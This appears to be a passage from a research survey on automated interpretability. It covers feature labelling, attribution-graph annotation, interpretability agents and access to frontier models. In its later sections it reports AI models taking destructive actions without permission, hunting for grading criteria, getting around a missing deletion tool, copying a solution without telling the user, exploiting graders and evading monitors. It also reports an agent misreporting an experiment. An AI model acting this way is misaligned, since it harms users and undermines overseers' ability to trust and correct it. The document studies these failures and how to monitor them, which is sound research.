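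| Label | Precision | Recall | Accuracy with random inactive passages | Accuracy with inactive "stop" passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The word stop" | 10% | 100% | Nearly 100% | 50% |
| "Stop after don't" | 100% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| "Stop after don't or won't" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A broad label can score very well against random text but no better than chance against difficult examples. The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow, because their features become more specific. One remedy that EleutherAI tried is to take the inactive passages from features with similar decoder directions. Another is to have a language model write new text from the label and check whether it activates the feature. Many of EleutherAI's labels failed this test, though that may be partly because the model writing the text was weak.

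### Describing what a feature does to the output

Some features are hard to understand from the text that activates them. EleutherAI found one in Pythia that was active on assorted prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation marks. It made the feminine pronouns "her", "she" and "herself" more likely to come next, which no description of its input would have revealed.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested two ways to label features by their output. The cheaper one multiplies the feature's direction $v_f$ by the matrix $W_U$ that the model uses to turn its final vector into token scores:

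$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

The explainer then reads the tokens with the highest and lowest values in $w$. This method takes one matrix multiplication and no input text. The other method amplifies the feature while the model processes random prompts, and records which tokens' scores change most.

To test a label, the researchers amplified the feature while the model wrote text, then did the same with each of two random features. A judge model had to pick the set of texts that matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For residual-stream SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, labels based on activating text succeeded 49% of the time, and output-based labels 55–57%. However, labels based on activating text were better at predicting what activates a feature.

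Combining the two kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests. For example, one feature was active on text about business competition and promoted words about war. Together, these suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither description captures alone. The output-based methods also helped find text that activates some features previously thought dead.

### Machine labels against human ones

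Transluce made the largest comparison with a human expert. Choi and colleagues labelled all 458,752 neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, with separate descriptions for positive and negative activations. GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned for the task, wrote 25 candidates for each description, and a small simulator picked the one that best predicted the neuron's activations.

The choice among candidates matters a lot. For one neuron, five candidates scored between 0.01 and 0.86. The highest-scoring candidate described fragments such as "ab" in "stab" and "LAB", while the lowest-scoring one mentioned "technical information or official documentation".

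For 100 random neurons, a human expert wrote descriptions from the same kind of evidence and could revise them after seeing their scores. On new passages, the machine's labels scored 0.61 on average and the expert's 0.55, and the machine's scored higher on 75 of the neurons. The simulator may have biased the results towards the machine, because Choi and colleagues had trained it on machine-written labels. With a general-purpose model as the simulator, the average scores were closer, at 0.38 for the machine and 0.34 for the expert.

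This is good evidence that machines can match a person at this task. It doesn't show that either set of labels is accurate in general, because most of the test passages activated the neuron strongly. The expert also tried only about three descriptions per neuron, while the machine had 25 attempts.

### What labelling costs

The Qwen team's SAEs for Qwen3.5-27B have 81,920 features at each of 64 layers, or 5.2 million in total. The human expert in the Transluce study took about 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that pace, labelling all of these features would take one person about 157 working years.

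A language model could label every feature for about $5,000, assuming a tenth of a cent per label. Having an agent run experiments on every feature would cost about $5 million, assuming $1 per feature. Published figures cover most of the range between these two costs. The most detailed figures for agents come from InterpAgent, a system that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) describe in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*.

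| Method | Cost per feature | Cost for 5.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| One label from GPT-4o mini, at July 2024 prices | $0.00016 | $840 |
| One label, assumed price | $0.001 | $5,200 |
| One label from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at July 2024 prices | $0.0034 | $18,000 |
| InterpAgent with GPT-4o mini, measured | $0.0061 | $32,000 |
| Best of 25 labels, Transluce | $0.023 | $121,000 |
| InterpAgent with GPT-5.4, estimated | $0.124 | $650,000 |
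| An agent's experiments, assumed price | $1 | $5.2 million |

Transluce spent $0.046 per neuron for two descriptions. The GPT-5.4 figure may be too low, because Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's estimate for GPT-4o mini, made the same way, is $0.002, about a third of the cost they measured. If the GPT-5.4 estimate is off by the same factor, the full suite would cost about $2 million. The published figures also exclude the cost of running the model being explained on enough text to find the passages that activate each feature.

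A large AI company could afford even the highest of these totals, and a single researcher could afford the lowest. Scoring labels can cost more than writing them. At EleutherAI's 2024 prices, scoring a million features on only five passages each cost $4,700 by simulation with GPT-4o mini and $125 by detection or fuzzing.

### From labels to mechanisms

Even a complete set of accurate labels would not explain how a model reaches an answer. The labels "Texas" and "say Austin" describe what two features respond to or promote, but not whether the first feature activates the second. Researchers need an attribution graph to trace that connection, and someone has to group the graph's nodes into readable steps.

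Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, automated the grouping of features. GPT-5 mini first describes each feature from five passages and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the descriptions of the 50 most influential features into named groups, adds the rest in batches, merges duplicate groups and drops irrelevant ones. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with 585 features.

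In a test on Gemma 2 2B with 100 questions like the one about the state containing Dallas, the method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97. In two of the other three, the feature was in the graph but the method missed it. As expected, suppressing the groups lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling their strength raised it.

On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, a judge read a group's description and tried to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group. It succeeded 67% of the time with the human groups, 81% with the machine's groups of similar size, and 22% with random groups. This test favours the machine, which forms groups by comparing written descriptions, which the judge also uses. A person may group two features that play the same part in the computation even if they look different.

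The method ignores the graph's edges and each feature's layer and position. This probably matters little for prompts about capitals, where the words "Texas" and "Austin" reveal most of the structure. On arithmetic, the groups were too coarse to show the known mechanism.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group neurons by what they do on the prompts instead of by their descriptions. Each neuron gets one profile of the input tokens that drive it and another of the output tokens it promotes or suppresses. If two neurons have an input similarity of $u$ and an output similarity of $v$, with negative values set to zero, their overall similarity on a prompt is

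$$\frac{2uv}{u+v}$$

If both neurons respond to "Dallas" but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, $v$ is zero and so is the overall similarity. This keeps neurons with opposite effects out of the same group.

On the capitals task in Llama 3.1 8B, ADAG's machine-written labels for eight groups of neurons predicted the groups' input profiles about as well as human labels did (mean correlation 0.77, against 0.78 for the human labels). The machine labels predicted the output profiles better (0.81 against 0.65), but the one for the "say Austin" group predicted that group's input profile less well than the human label did (0.44 against 0.67). ADAG also found groups of neurons that contributed to a jailbreak for harmful medical advice and could be used to steer the model. A person still has to choose the number of groups.

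Automated annotation also lets researchers look for mechanisms they hadn't thought of. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each graph was, and read the top ten themselves. They found two of the ten interesting, which is a low yield from 1,000 graphs but required little reading. In one, features for rivers were active before the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the text had not mentioned water.

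### Agents that revise their own explanations

A one-shot labeller has to work with the passages it gets, but an agent can test its first idea and change it. An agent is a language model that can run code and decide what to do next. An early example was MAIA, which studied neurons in image models. Given a question such as "What activates neuron 42?", it could create or edit images, measure the neuron's response and plan another experiment.

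InterpAgent does this for language models, as Goodfire's agents did for neurons. One part searches for features that distinguish groups of prompts, and another explains those features. For each proposed label, the explaining agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, then runs them through the model. It scores the label on seven measures, identifies the weakest score and revises the label, usually up to four times.

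This helped with a feature in Gemma 2 whose original label referred to "knowledge and understanding" about technology. The label didn't mention that the text activating the feature was informal French. Prompts based on the original label activated the feature no more than the controls did, while prompts based on the best revised label activated it much more strongly.

The overall results are less convincing than they first appear. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report how often a revised label ranked above the original, and the same model wrote both labels.

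| Model writing the labels | Features | Original label ranked best | A revised label ranked best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |

The original label competes with up to four revised ones. If all five were equally good, each would rank first a fifth of the time, so a revised label would rank first for 80% of features. The Claude and Gemini results are close to 80%. With GPT-4o mini, the original ranked first more than a fifth of the time, so revision may have made the typical label worse. Comparing the original with a single final label on new passages would be a fairer test.

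The search has better support. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ran it on neurons in one of OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, where researchers had already identified four neurons that are important for closing strings in Python code. The search found two of the four in under two minutes, compared with about a day of work by hand. One of the neurons it missed responds to both single and double quotation marks, so that neuron's activity did not distinguish the groups of prompts.

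### Agents that improve the dictionary itself

Agents can also work on the tools. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* describes an experiment from March 2026 in which Chanin asked Claude Opus 4.6 to improve SAEs on SynthSAEBench, the synthetic benchmark with known features. Claude repeatedly chose an idea, wrote the code, trained an SAE and reported the result.

The main measure was F1, which combines precision and recall:

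$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The best SAE that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had tested scored 0.88. Claude raised the score to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day, with occasional suggestions from Chanin. The final score matched that of a classifier trained on the true answers. One improvement came from a 2010 paper on dictionary learning that Chanin had not known about. Without being prompted, Claude found the paper and adapted its algorithm, which refines the feature strengths over several steps.

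Nobody knows whether the improvements help with real language models. Chanin's early tests gave mixed results, and the new encoder seemed to fail at the setting that had worked best on synthetic data. Scores on real models are so noisy that properly testing one change can cost more than $1,000 in computation. Chanin suspects that Claude fitted its design too closely to one synthetic model, and he plans to test the design on others.

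Claude was also overconfident. In one run, a bug kept its code from testing the new idea, but Claude reported that the idea didn't work. It corrected the mistake only after Chanin told it to check the code. It also tended to keep building on its first successes instead of trying something different.

Agents can run so many experiments that the best result may owe its score to luck. If 100 equally good designs have scores that vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best will score about 0.025 above the average. An agent that keeps the winner will report an improvement that isn't real. The usual remedy is to choose the winner on one set of data and report its score on another. For Transluce's best-of-25 labels, scores on new passages differed from the original scores by only 0.04 on average, so luck had not greatly inflated them.

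### Planted answers and skipped experiments

The most direct way to check an agent is to give it a model whose mechanism is already known. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) does this with 84 small transformers trained to implement known programs, such as counting or sorting. The agents received the relevant attention heads and feed-forward layers, 163 in all, and had to explain what each one did and what task each model performed.

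Khan and colleagues' agent, HyVE, examines a component, proposes a role for it and tests the proposal by changing the component's activations. It gets up to three attempts. Two judge models graded each explanation, and the lower grade was kept. Khan and colleagues also tried three of the models on a ten-component circuit for addition in Llama 3 8B, where people graded the answers.

| Model running HyVE | Tasks identified | Component descriptions (0–1) | Code that ran without errors | Correct on Llama 3 8B |
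|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 0.59 | 80% | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 0.58 | 93% | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 0.46 | 52% | 6 of 10 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 25% | 0.25 | 62% | – |

The first three models usually proposed roles that fitted their observations. Most failures came later, when they designed an incomplete test or wrote code that didn't run. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only about half of its code ran.

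Gemini did best on the planted tasks in small artificial models and worst on Llama 3 8B, where it often assumed that a component caused the answer because the component's activations were correlated with the answer. Ten components are too few to reliably rank the models being compared, but they do show that success on planted circuits may not carry over to natural ones.

An agent can also reach the correct answer without intervening on the model. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It identified the task as often as HyVE did, 76.7% of the time, but it changed the model's activations in only 15 cases. In 12, it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it inferred the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model. Graders would miss this if they checked only the final answers, but they could see it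 in a log of which experiments ran successfully.

### Replicating published work

Published circuits are a more natural test, but agents may have memorized the answers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six circuits that researchers had already explained. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component analysis. Its explanations were often similar to the published ones.

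So were those of a one-shot system that received a fixed set of experimental results and could not run its own experiments. The agent's extra work therefore did not consistently improve its results on this measure. The agent did test its ideas on new kinds of prompts, which could make its explanations more reliable, but a comparison of final answers does not measure that.

One of the circuits was for sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 completes with "Mary". When asked directly, Claude could list this circuit's attention heads and their roles from memory. During the analysis, it never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper.

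To test whether Claude was relying on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with scrambled ones. Performance fell substantially once more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, so Claude was using the experimental results. Performance changed little below that level, which could mean that Claude fell back on memory or that it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

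The published answers can be wrong too. An earlier paper labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. In 150 ordinary passages, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that disagreed with the paper would have lost marks for a reasonable answer.

Haklay and colleagues suggest a way to check an agent's grouping of attention heads without comparing it to a published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so the agent's groups are more credible if swaps within a group have less effect than swaps between groups. The agent's groups did better on average than random ones but usually worse than the human experts' groups. This check tests only whether the right heads are together, so an agent could group them perfectly and still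 describe their job incorrectly.

Results also varied considerably from run to run. Repeating an analysis is a useful first check, but two runs of the same model can rely on the same memorized information and make the same mistake. Agreement is stronger evidence if the second run uses a different model, new prompts and no access to the first answer. For claims about a particular feature, the second run should also use a second dictionary, since many features depend on the random seed.

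### Interventions and random directions

If a feature is labeled as making the model write Portuguese, amplifying it should make the model write Portuguese. But adding any large vector to a model's activations can change its output, so a fair test compares the feature with a random direction of the same length. The rule-based method in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) includes a similar control for groups of features, which replaces them with matched random ones.

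*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents using a random-direction control. The agents had to find the best feature for each of 20 concepts, including Portuguese, cats and descriptions of medical symptoms, among 131,072 features in one layer of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They wrote their own test passages and never saw the ones used for the final score.

A judge rated how strongly the model's answers expressed the concept, from 0 to 4. If $T_f$ is the average rating with the chosen feature amplified, $T_0$ the rating without any change and $T_r$ the rating with a random direction, the steering score is

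$$100 \times \max\left(0,\ \frac{T_f - \max(T_0, T_r)}{4}\right)$$

If the ratings were 2.5 for the feature, 0.2 for the unchanged model and 0.5 for the random direction, the score would be $100 \times (2.5 - 0.5)/4 = 50$. Without the random-direction control, it would be 57.5.

The agents were good at finding features that distinguish a concept from similar text. On a scale where 100 is perfect separation, the best agent scored 92.9 and features chosen by human experts scored 98.9. Steering was much harder, with the best agent scoring 31.5 and the experts' features 57.8. AxBench had found the same gap between detecting a concept and producing it.

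Some agents designed good experiments and then misread the results. Claude Opus 5 looked for a Portuguese feature by comparing matching sentences in three languages, but it chose one that was more active on the English sentence (4.5) than on the Portuguese one (3.8). Amplifying that feature produced no Portuguese. GLM-5.2 was looking for a medical symptoms feature and chose one that was strongly active on a patient history with no symptoms. It described this response as negligible in its report.

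The same agents could also test features carefully. On another task, Claude Opus 5 found a candidate feature for cats that was active on sentences about the animal. It then tried the phrases "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter", which also activated the feature, and correctly rejected the candidate because it detected the letters "cat" rather than the animal.

Mistakes like the Portuguese one are easy to catch automatically, because the numbers in the agent's log contradict its conclusion. A second program could recompute each comparison and flag any feature that is more active on the controls than on the target. It would not catch an agent that left out the right control, for example by testing a label for "stop" only on random text.

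People can still check a sample. If 10% of the 5.2 million labels in a large suite were wrong, a random sample of 300 would usually estimate the error rate to within about 3.5 percentage points. Checking the sample at the pace of Transluce's expert would take 18 hours. But a particular feature, such as one for deception, would have about a 1 in 17,000 chance of being in the sample, so any feature that matters to a safety claim needs its own tests, with difficult controls and an intervention on the original model.

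## Applying the methods to trillion-parameter and proprietary models

An agent can test a feature only if it can run the model and read its activations. Doing this for a trillion-parameter open-weight model is mainly an engineering problem, which Goodfire has partly solved. For a proprietary model, outsiders also need the developer's permission. Explaining an answer thousands of tokens long is a scientific problem that more processors alone won't solve.

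### An overnight run on Kimi K2 Thinking

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. The run covered 3 billion tokens, about half as much text as English Wikipedia, and recorded the residual stream at a single layer. At 100 tokens per second, the run would have taken about a year, so Goodfire modified SGLang, an open-source program for serving large models to many users at once.

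The techniques that make SGLang fast also make activations harder to collect. SGLang splits the model across eight processors, merges unrelated texts into one batch and cuts long texts into pieces. Goodfire recorded the stream just after the processors combined their results, so it didn't have to assemble each vector from eight parts. It also saved the source and position of every activation to sort the mixed batches back into separate texts. A background process moved the data off the processors without stalling the model.

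Goodfire could prepare the model's responses in advance and then collect activations by running the model over the finished text, without generating any text during the run. Processing existing text is faster than generating it because the model can process many tokens at once instead of waiting for each token before producing the next.

Each group of eight processors handled 14,000 tokens per second, so ten groups could finish the job in six hours, or 480 processor-hours. Goodfire gives no price, but at an assumed $3 per processor-hour, the run would cost about $1,400. The compressed activations took up 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes per token. Storing sixty layers would take about 2 petabytes, still far less than Google DeepMind stored for Gemma Scope 2.

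Goodfire trained one SAE on these activations, which probably took less compute than collecting them. If the residual stream has 7,000 dimensions and the SAE has 16 features per dimension, it would have about 1.6 billion weights. At six operations per weight per token, one pass through the data would take about 20 hours on a single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed.

Goodfire describes its results in much less detail than its engineering. It presents some features and uses them to steer the model, including while the model is still reasoning. It doesn't report the reconstruction error, the share of dead features, the accuracy of the labels or how often steering worked, and it didn't trace a circuit. A full cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with the same assumed dimensions and 60 layers would have about 1.5 trillion weights, more than the model itself. The run shows that a small company can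 collect activations from a model of this size, but it provides little evidence about whether the resulting features are faithful.

### Expert routing

Kimi K2 Thinking is a mixture-of-experts model. In each mixture layer, the router scores every expert and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{i \in S(x)} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

where $S(x)$ is the set of chosen experts, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i(x)$ is the weight the router gives it.

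An SAE on the residual stream can be trained without accounting for expert routing, because its input is the sum after the layer has finished. A transcoder, however, has to reproduce how the layer turns its input into its output. If a researcher trains one transcoder for the whole layer, its features won't show which experts produced the output. Training one for each expert preserves that information but leaves less data for each. If a layer has 256 experts and uses eight per token, each expert processes an average of one token in 32, so 3 billion tokens of text would provide only about 94 million examples per expert, and fewer for experts used less often.

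Routing also makes a model's behaviour less predictable under intervention. If only one expert can be active, and two have scores of 2.0 and 1.9, lowering the first score by 0.2 replaces one expert's entire output with the other's. A graph can avoid this jump by fixing the choice of experts, as it does with attention, but it then can't explain why the router chose them. Suppressing a feature in the original model may still change which experts are chosen in later layers. A researcher could measure how much of the effect comes from this change by repeating the intervention with the original experts held in place.

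These problems don't rule out tracing. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model, already has a public cross-layer transcoder (CLT). But the model is about one-fiftieth the size of Kimi K2 Thinking.

Some newer models have several residual streams instead of one, which can complicate the choice of what to record. Lin built interp-engine to read and change these streams too, using the same names for equivalent points in different models. Researchers can therefore access the streams, but they still have to decide whether to train one dictionary on all of them together or a separate one for each.

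### Ten thousand tokens, ten thousand graphs

Frontier models often reason at length before they answer, and agents add files, search results and program output to their context. Because an attribution graph explains only one token, a complete account of a 10,000-token answer would take 10,000 graphs. One person annotating them by hand, at one to two hours per graph, would need five to ten working years. Automatic grouping at 5 to 60 cents per graph would cost $500 to $6,000, though those prices come from short prompts on a small model.

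The graphs also get larger as the text gets longer. Ameisen and colleagues report about a hundred active features per token, so an answer of 10,000 tokens would have about a million. At one backward pass per feature, building a graph from scratch for each token in the answer would take about 5 billion passes.

Most of that work would be repetition, because later tokens can't affect earlier ones and the edges between two early features are therefore the same in every later graph. A program that reused those edges would need about a million passes for the features, plus at least one for each of the 10,000 outputs. The full table of edges would still have about 500 billion entries before pruning, or a terabyte at two bytes each.

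Explaining attention is harder still, because it requires comparing about 10,000 pairs of features per head for every pair of tokens. In a context of 100,000 tokens, the last token can attend to all the others, so explaining one head's attention from that token means comparing about a billion pairs of features.

Researchers don't need to explain every token, since many are predictable from grammar or copied from earlier text. If only 5% of the tokens in the answer matter, 500 graphs would be enough, but it isn't obvious which 500 to choose. Suppose a model works out at token 400 that a sum is 95 and repeats the number at the end of its answer. A graph of the final "95" may show only that the model copied it. To find the calculation, the researcher has to go back to token 400, which may itself depend on an earlier choice. The written text links these graphs, and the tracing method treats that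 text as given.

Interventions have a similar problem, because changing a feature early in an answer may change the next word and then everything after it. The new answer can't be compared with the old one token by token, so researchers have to generate many answers with and without the change and compare how often each outcome occurs.

Anthropic used this approach in its April 2026 system card (a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers found sessions in which the model, working as a coding agent, had taken a destructive action without permission, such as deleting files or overwriting another developer's work. They cut each transcript just before that action and had the model continue from there many times. They then repeated this while adding a vector to the residual stream at every token.

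Steering with vectors for calm, positive emotions made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Vectors for frustration, paranoia, and traits such as caution and perfectionism had the opposite effect. Anthropic suspects that positive emotions push the model to act immediately, while negative ones make it stop and think. In unsteered sessions, positive emotions were also more active before destructive actions, and negative ones were less active.

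This is a practical way to study long outputs because it measures the effect on a whole decision. It can't replace an attribution graph, though, because it doesn't trace the steps between the emotion and the action. It would also take about 300 continuations with the vector and 300 without it to reliably distinguish a 20% rate of destructive actions from 30%.

### What developers have published about their own models

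Developers can apply any of these methods to their own models. They have published work on newer models over time, but the most detailed circuits still come from an older model.

| Model | Date of publication | Main methods | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | May 2024 | SAEs with up to 34 million features | One layer |
| GPT-4 | June 2024 | SAE with 16 million features | One layer |
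| Claude 3.5 Haiku | March 2025 | CLT with up to 30 million features; attribution graphs | All layers |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | SAE features, steering | One layer for the SAE |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Probes; descriptions of activations in words | Most of post-training |

Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to be the largest production model whose developer has published attribution graphs with a full account of the method. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the model's size, but Haiku is the company's smallest and cheapest line of models. The graphs are therefore evidence that circuit tracing works on a commercial model, but not that it works on the largest ones.

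Anthropic trained an SAE on one layer about two-thirds of the way through Mythos Preview. In some cases the researchers used gradients to find which of the SAE's features most influenced an output, but one layer is not enough to trace a circuit.

The researchers mainly used the SAE to search for bad behaviour during training. They started with a list of concepts, including deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). An automated system wrote pairs of contrasting texts to find features for each concept. The researchers periodically sampled transcripts from training and recorded each feature's highest activation. They flagged a transcript if that value was in the top 1% for a reference set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those with an innocent explanation, such as a story about a deceitful character.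 People read the most worrying ones.

In one episode the system found, a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched a computer for the criteria that would determine its score. In another, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt and shame was active while it considered doing this. Anthropic worried that rewarding such a solution might teach the model to ignore restrictions more generally.

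These examples show that features can direct people to transcripts they would otherwise have missed, but not how many relevant transcripts the system missed or how many flags were false alarms. A threshold at the top 1% flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts for each feature. With 50 features that activate independently, about 40% would get at least one flag, so the later sorting has to be very accurate.

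A feature's label also doesn't fully predict its effect. Features related to breaking rules sometimes made Mythos Preview more likely to misbehave and sometimes less, because the model may stop when it detects a violation. A monitor that treated every such feature as a sign of bad intent would therefore flag some cases in which the model was avoiding a violation.

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, described broader monitoring with simpler tools. The researchers trained probes to detect concerns such as dishonesty and awareness of being tested, and ran them on every transcript during most of post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They investigated flagged transcripts with a tool that describes activations in words.

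A probe for boredom flagged a transcript in which the model had found the finished solution to a coding task in the project's history, copied from it and not told the user. This was a lucky find, but it also suggests that the probe detects more than boredom. Anthropic sometimes fixed problems that the monitoring revealed but never trained directly on the probes' scores. Doing so could teach a model to avoid detection by the probe rather than to stop the behaviour.

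### What outsiders can see

A customer of a proprietary model can rule out some explanations of its behaviour by varying the prompt and looking for patterns in the answers. A model that names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas has probably memorised the answer if it fails on every other city. If it succeeds on all of them, it may be identifying the state first, or it may have memorised a capital for each city. Anthropic could separate these possibilities in Haiku by replacing the "Texas" features with California ones, which no sequence of ordinary prompts can do.

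Independent evaluators have had better access than customers, but mostly to other kinds of evidence. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside their companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company provided its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

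A model's raw reasoning is valuable and much easier to read than its activations, but the model may be able to control what it writes. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, ranks the model among the most capable the company has tested at controlling its written reasoning and at completing hidden tasks without detection. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. As models get better at this, evaluators will increasingly need evidence from activations.

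Some reviews have relied entirely on documents. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have removed parts of their review or blocked its publication, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept their conclusions. Such a review can find gaps in a company's argument, but it can't show whether the company interpreted its own model correctly.

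Access improved in October 2026, when Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and had begun talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. The stated aim is to narrow the gap between what evaluators know about a company's systems and what the company knows. But employee-like access doesn't necessarily include activations, since many employees of an AI company have no reason to use them.

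Publishing evidence about proprietary models is a separate problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, not the inside of a model. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the confidential details might speed up its competitors' work. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

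An interpretability audit could face the same restrictions. Activations, the size of each layer and the texts that activate a feature might all reveal how a company built its model. An evaluator could check a circuit and report that it was correct, but everyone else would have to trust the evaluator.

### Other routes to the activations

Embedding outside researchers in a company works for a few investigations, but it won't let hundreds of them try their own ideas. Remote execution could give more of them access. The developer would keep the weights on its own servers and run experiments that outsiders submit as code. The NNsight project already offers this for open-weight models that are too large for most researchers to run. A user specifies which activations to read or change, and the server sends back only the requested results.

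For a proprietary model, the developer would probably restrict what leaves the server. In Goodfire's Kimi run, one layer's activations take up 11 kilobytes per token, or 11 megabytes for a 1,000-token prompt. The change in an answer's probability when a feature is suppressed is a single number. A system that returned only such numbers would reveal much less about the model but still let outsiders test a published circuit with their own prompts and controls.

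Two risks would remain. A user who can change activations may be able to suppress the features that make a model refuse dangerous requests, so the developer would have to screen the experiments or withhold the text they produce. The server might also run a different model from the public product, and outsiders would need a way to check. They could send both the same prompts, which the developer hadn't seen in advance, and compare the answers, along with the token probabilities if the public interface provides them.

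A developer could also release a dictionary without releasing the model. Outsiders could then look for near-duplicate features or compare two training runs, but they couldn't find out whether a "deception" feature was active on a new prompt, because the dictionary's encoder needs the model's activations as input. If the developer also offered a service that took in text and returned the active features, outsiders could test the labels against difficult examples and look for absorption. Testing whether a feature causes a behaviour would still require interventions on the model.

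Of these options, remote execution seems best for replication, and embedded evaluators seem best for questions that require confidential knowledge of how a company trained its model. Both need the company's agreement, so they can't replace research on models that anyone can download.

### Carrying findings from open models to closed ones

Most outside researchers can examine only open-weight models, and hope that what they learn also applies to proprietary ones. Some of it probably does, because most models are transformers trained to predict similar text, which poses many of the same problems. Researchers found the Texas step in Claude 3.5 Haiku using a CLT and in Llama 3.1 8B using the model's own neurons. Different companies trained the two models and different teams traced them with different methods, so the agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence.

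Methods should carry over more easily than particular findings. Researchers developed SAEs on very small models, and Anthropic later found them useful on Mythos Preview. Kimi K2 Thinking is much closer in size to frontier models than earlier open-weight test cases, so work on it should reveal many of the practical problems before anyone faces them on a proprietary model.

Some internal representations also persist through extensive further training. When Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with the earlier version trained only to predict text, the emotion vectors had mostly similar activations on the same passages. Many of the destructive behaviours were also already present in the earlier version. If these representations and behaviours come mainly from ordinary text, other companies' models may well share them.

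The case against using open-weight models as stand-ins for proprietary ones is strongest for behaviour that depends on how a company trained its model. Anthropic studied how often a version of Mythos 5 showed signs of thinking about the system that would grade its work. The model showed these signs more often in coding exercises that the company had already classed as open to exploitation. Signs that it was trying to exploit the grader appeared almost exclusively in those exercises. Another company's model, trained on other exercises, might not have this habit or might have a different one. Outsiders who don't know what the exercises were can't reproduce them on an open-weight model.

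Findings may not carry over between versions of one model. Anthropic did its internal analyses of Mythos Preview on various early versions, and warns that the behaviour it describes may not fully represent the final one. It gives a stronger warning about the version of Mythos 5 it used to study grading. If a developer can't assume that its findings will hold for the released model, an outsider has less reason to assume that a finding applies to another company's model.

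Individual features are the least likely to carry over to another model. When Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same activations, fewer than half of the features matched. A feature number or threshold from Qwen therefore has no meaning in Claude, and even the same label may describe a different set of examples. Researchers would have to find the concept again in the new model and repeat the interventions.

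A finding from an open model can still provide a prediction to test through an ordinary interface. Haiku adds 36 and 59 by working out the last digit and the approximate size of the answer along separate paths. If a proprietary model does the same, its mistakes should often have the correct last digit, such as 85 or 105 instead of 95. Mistakes with random last digits would be evidence against this explanation. But finding the predicted mistakes would not prove it, because a model that added the columns one at a time and failed to carry the 1 would also answer 85.

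## Translating activations directly into words

The tool that Anthropic used to investigate flagged transcripts from Claude Mythos 5 describes activations in ordinary language. Methods like this don't use a feature dictionary, so nobody has to label millions of features before reading what a model represents at a given token. They mainly save labour, because a person or an agent can read the output immediately, but checking whether it is true is harder. They still need the model's activations, so outsiders can't use them on proprietary models.

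### Natural language autoencoders

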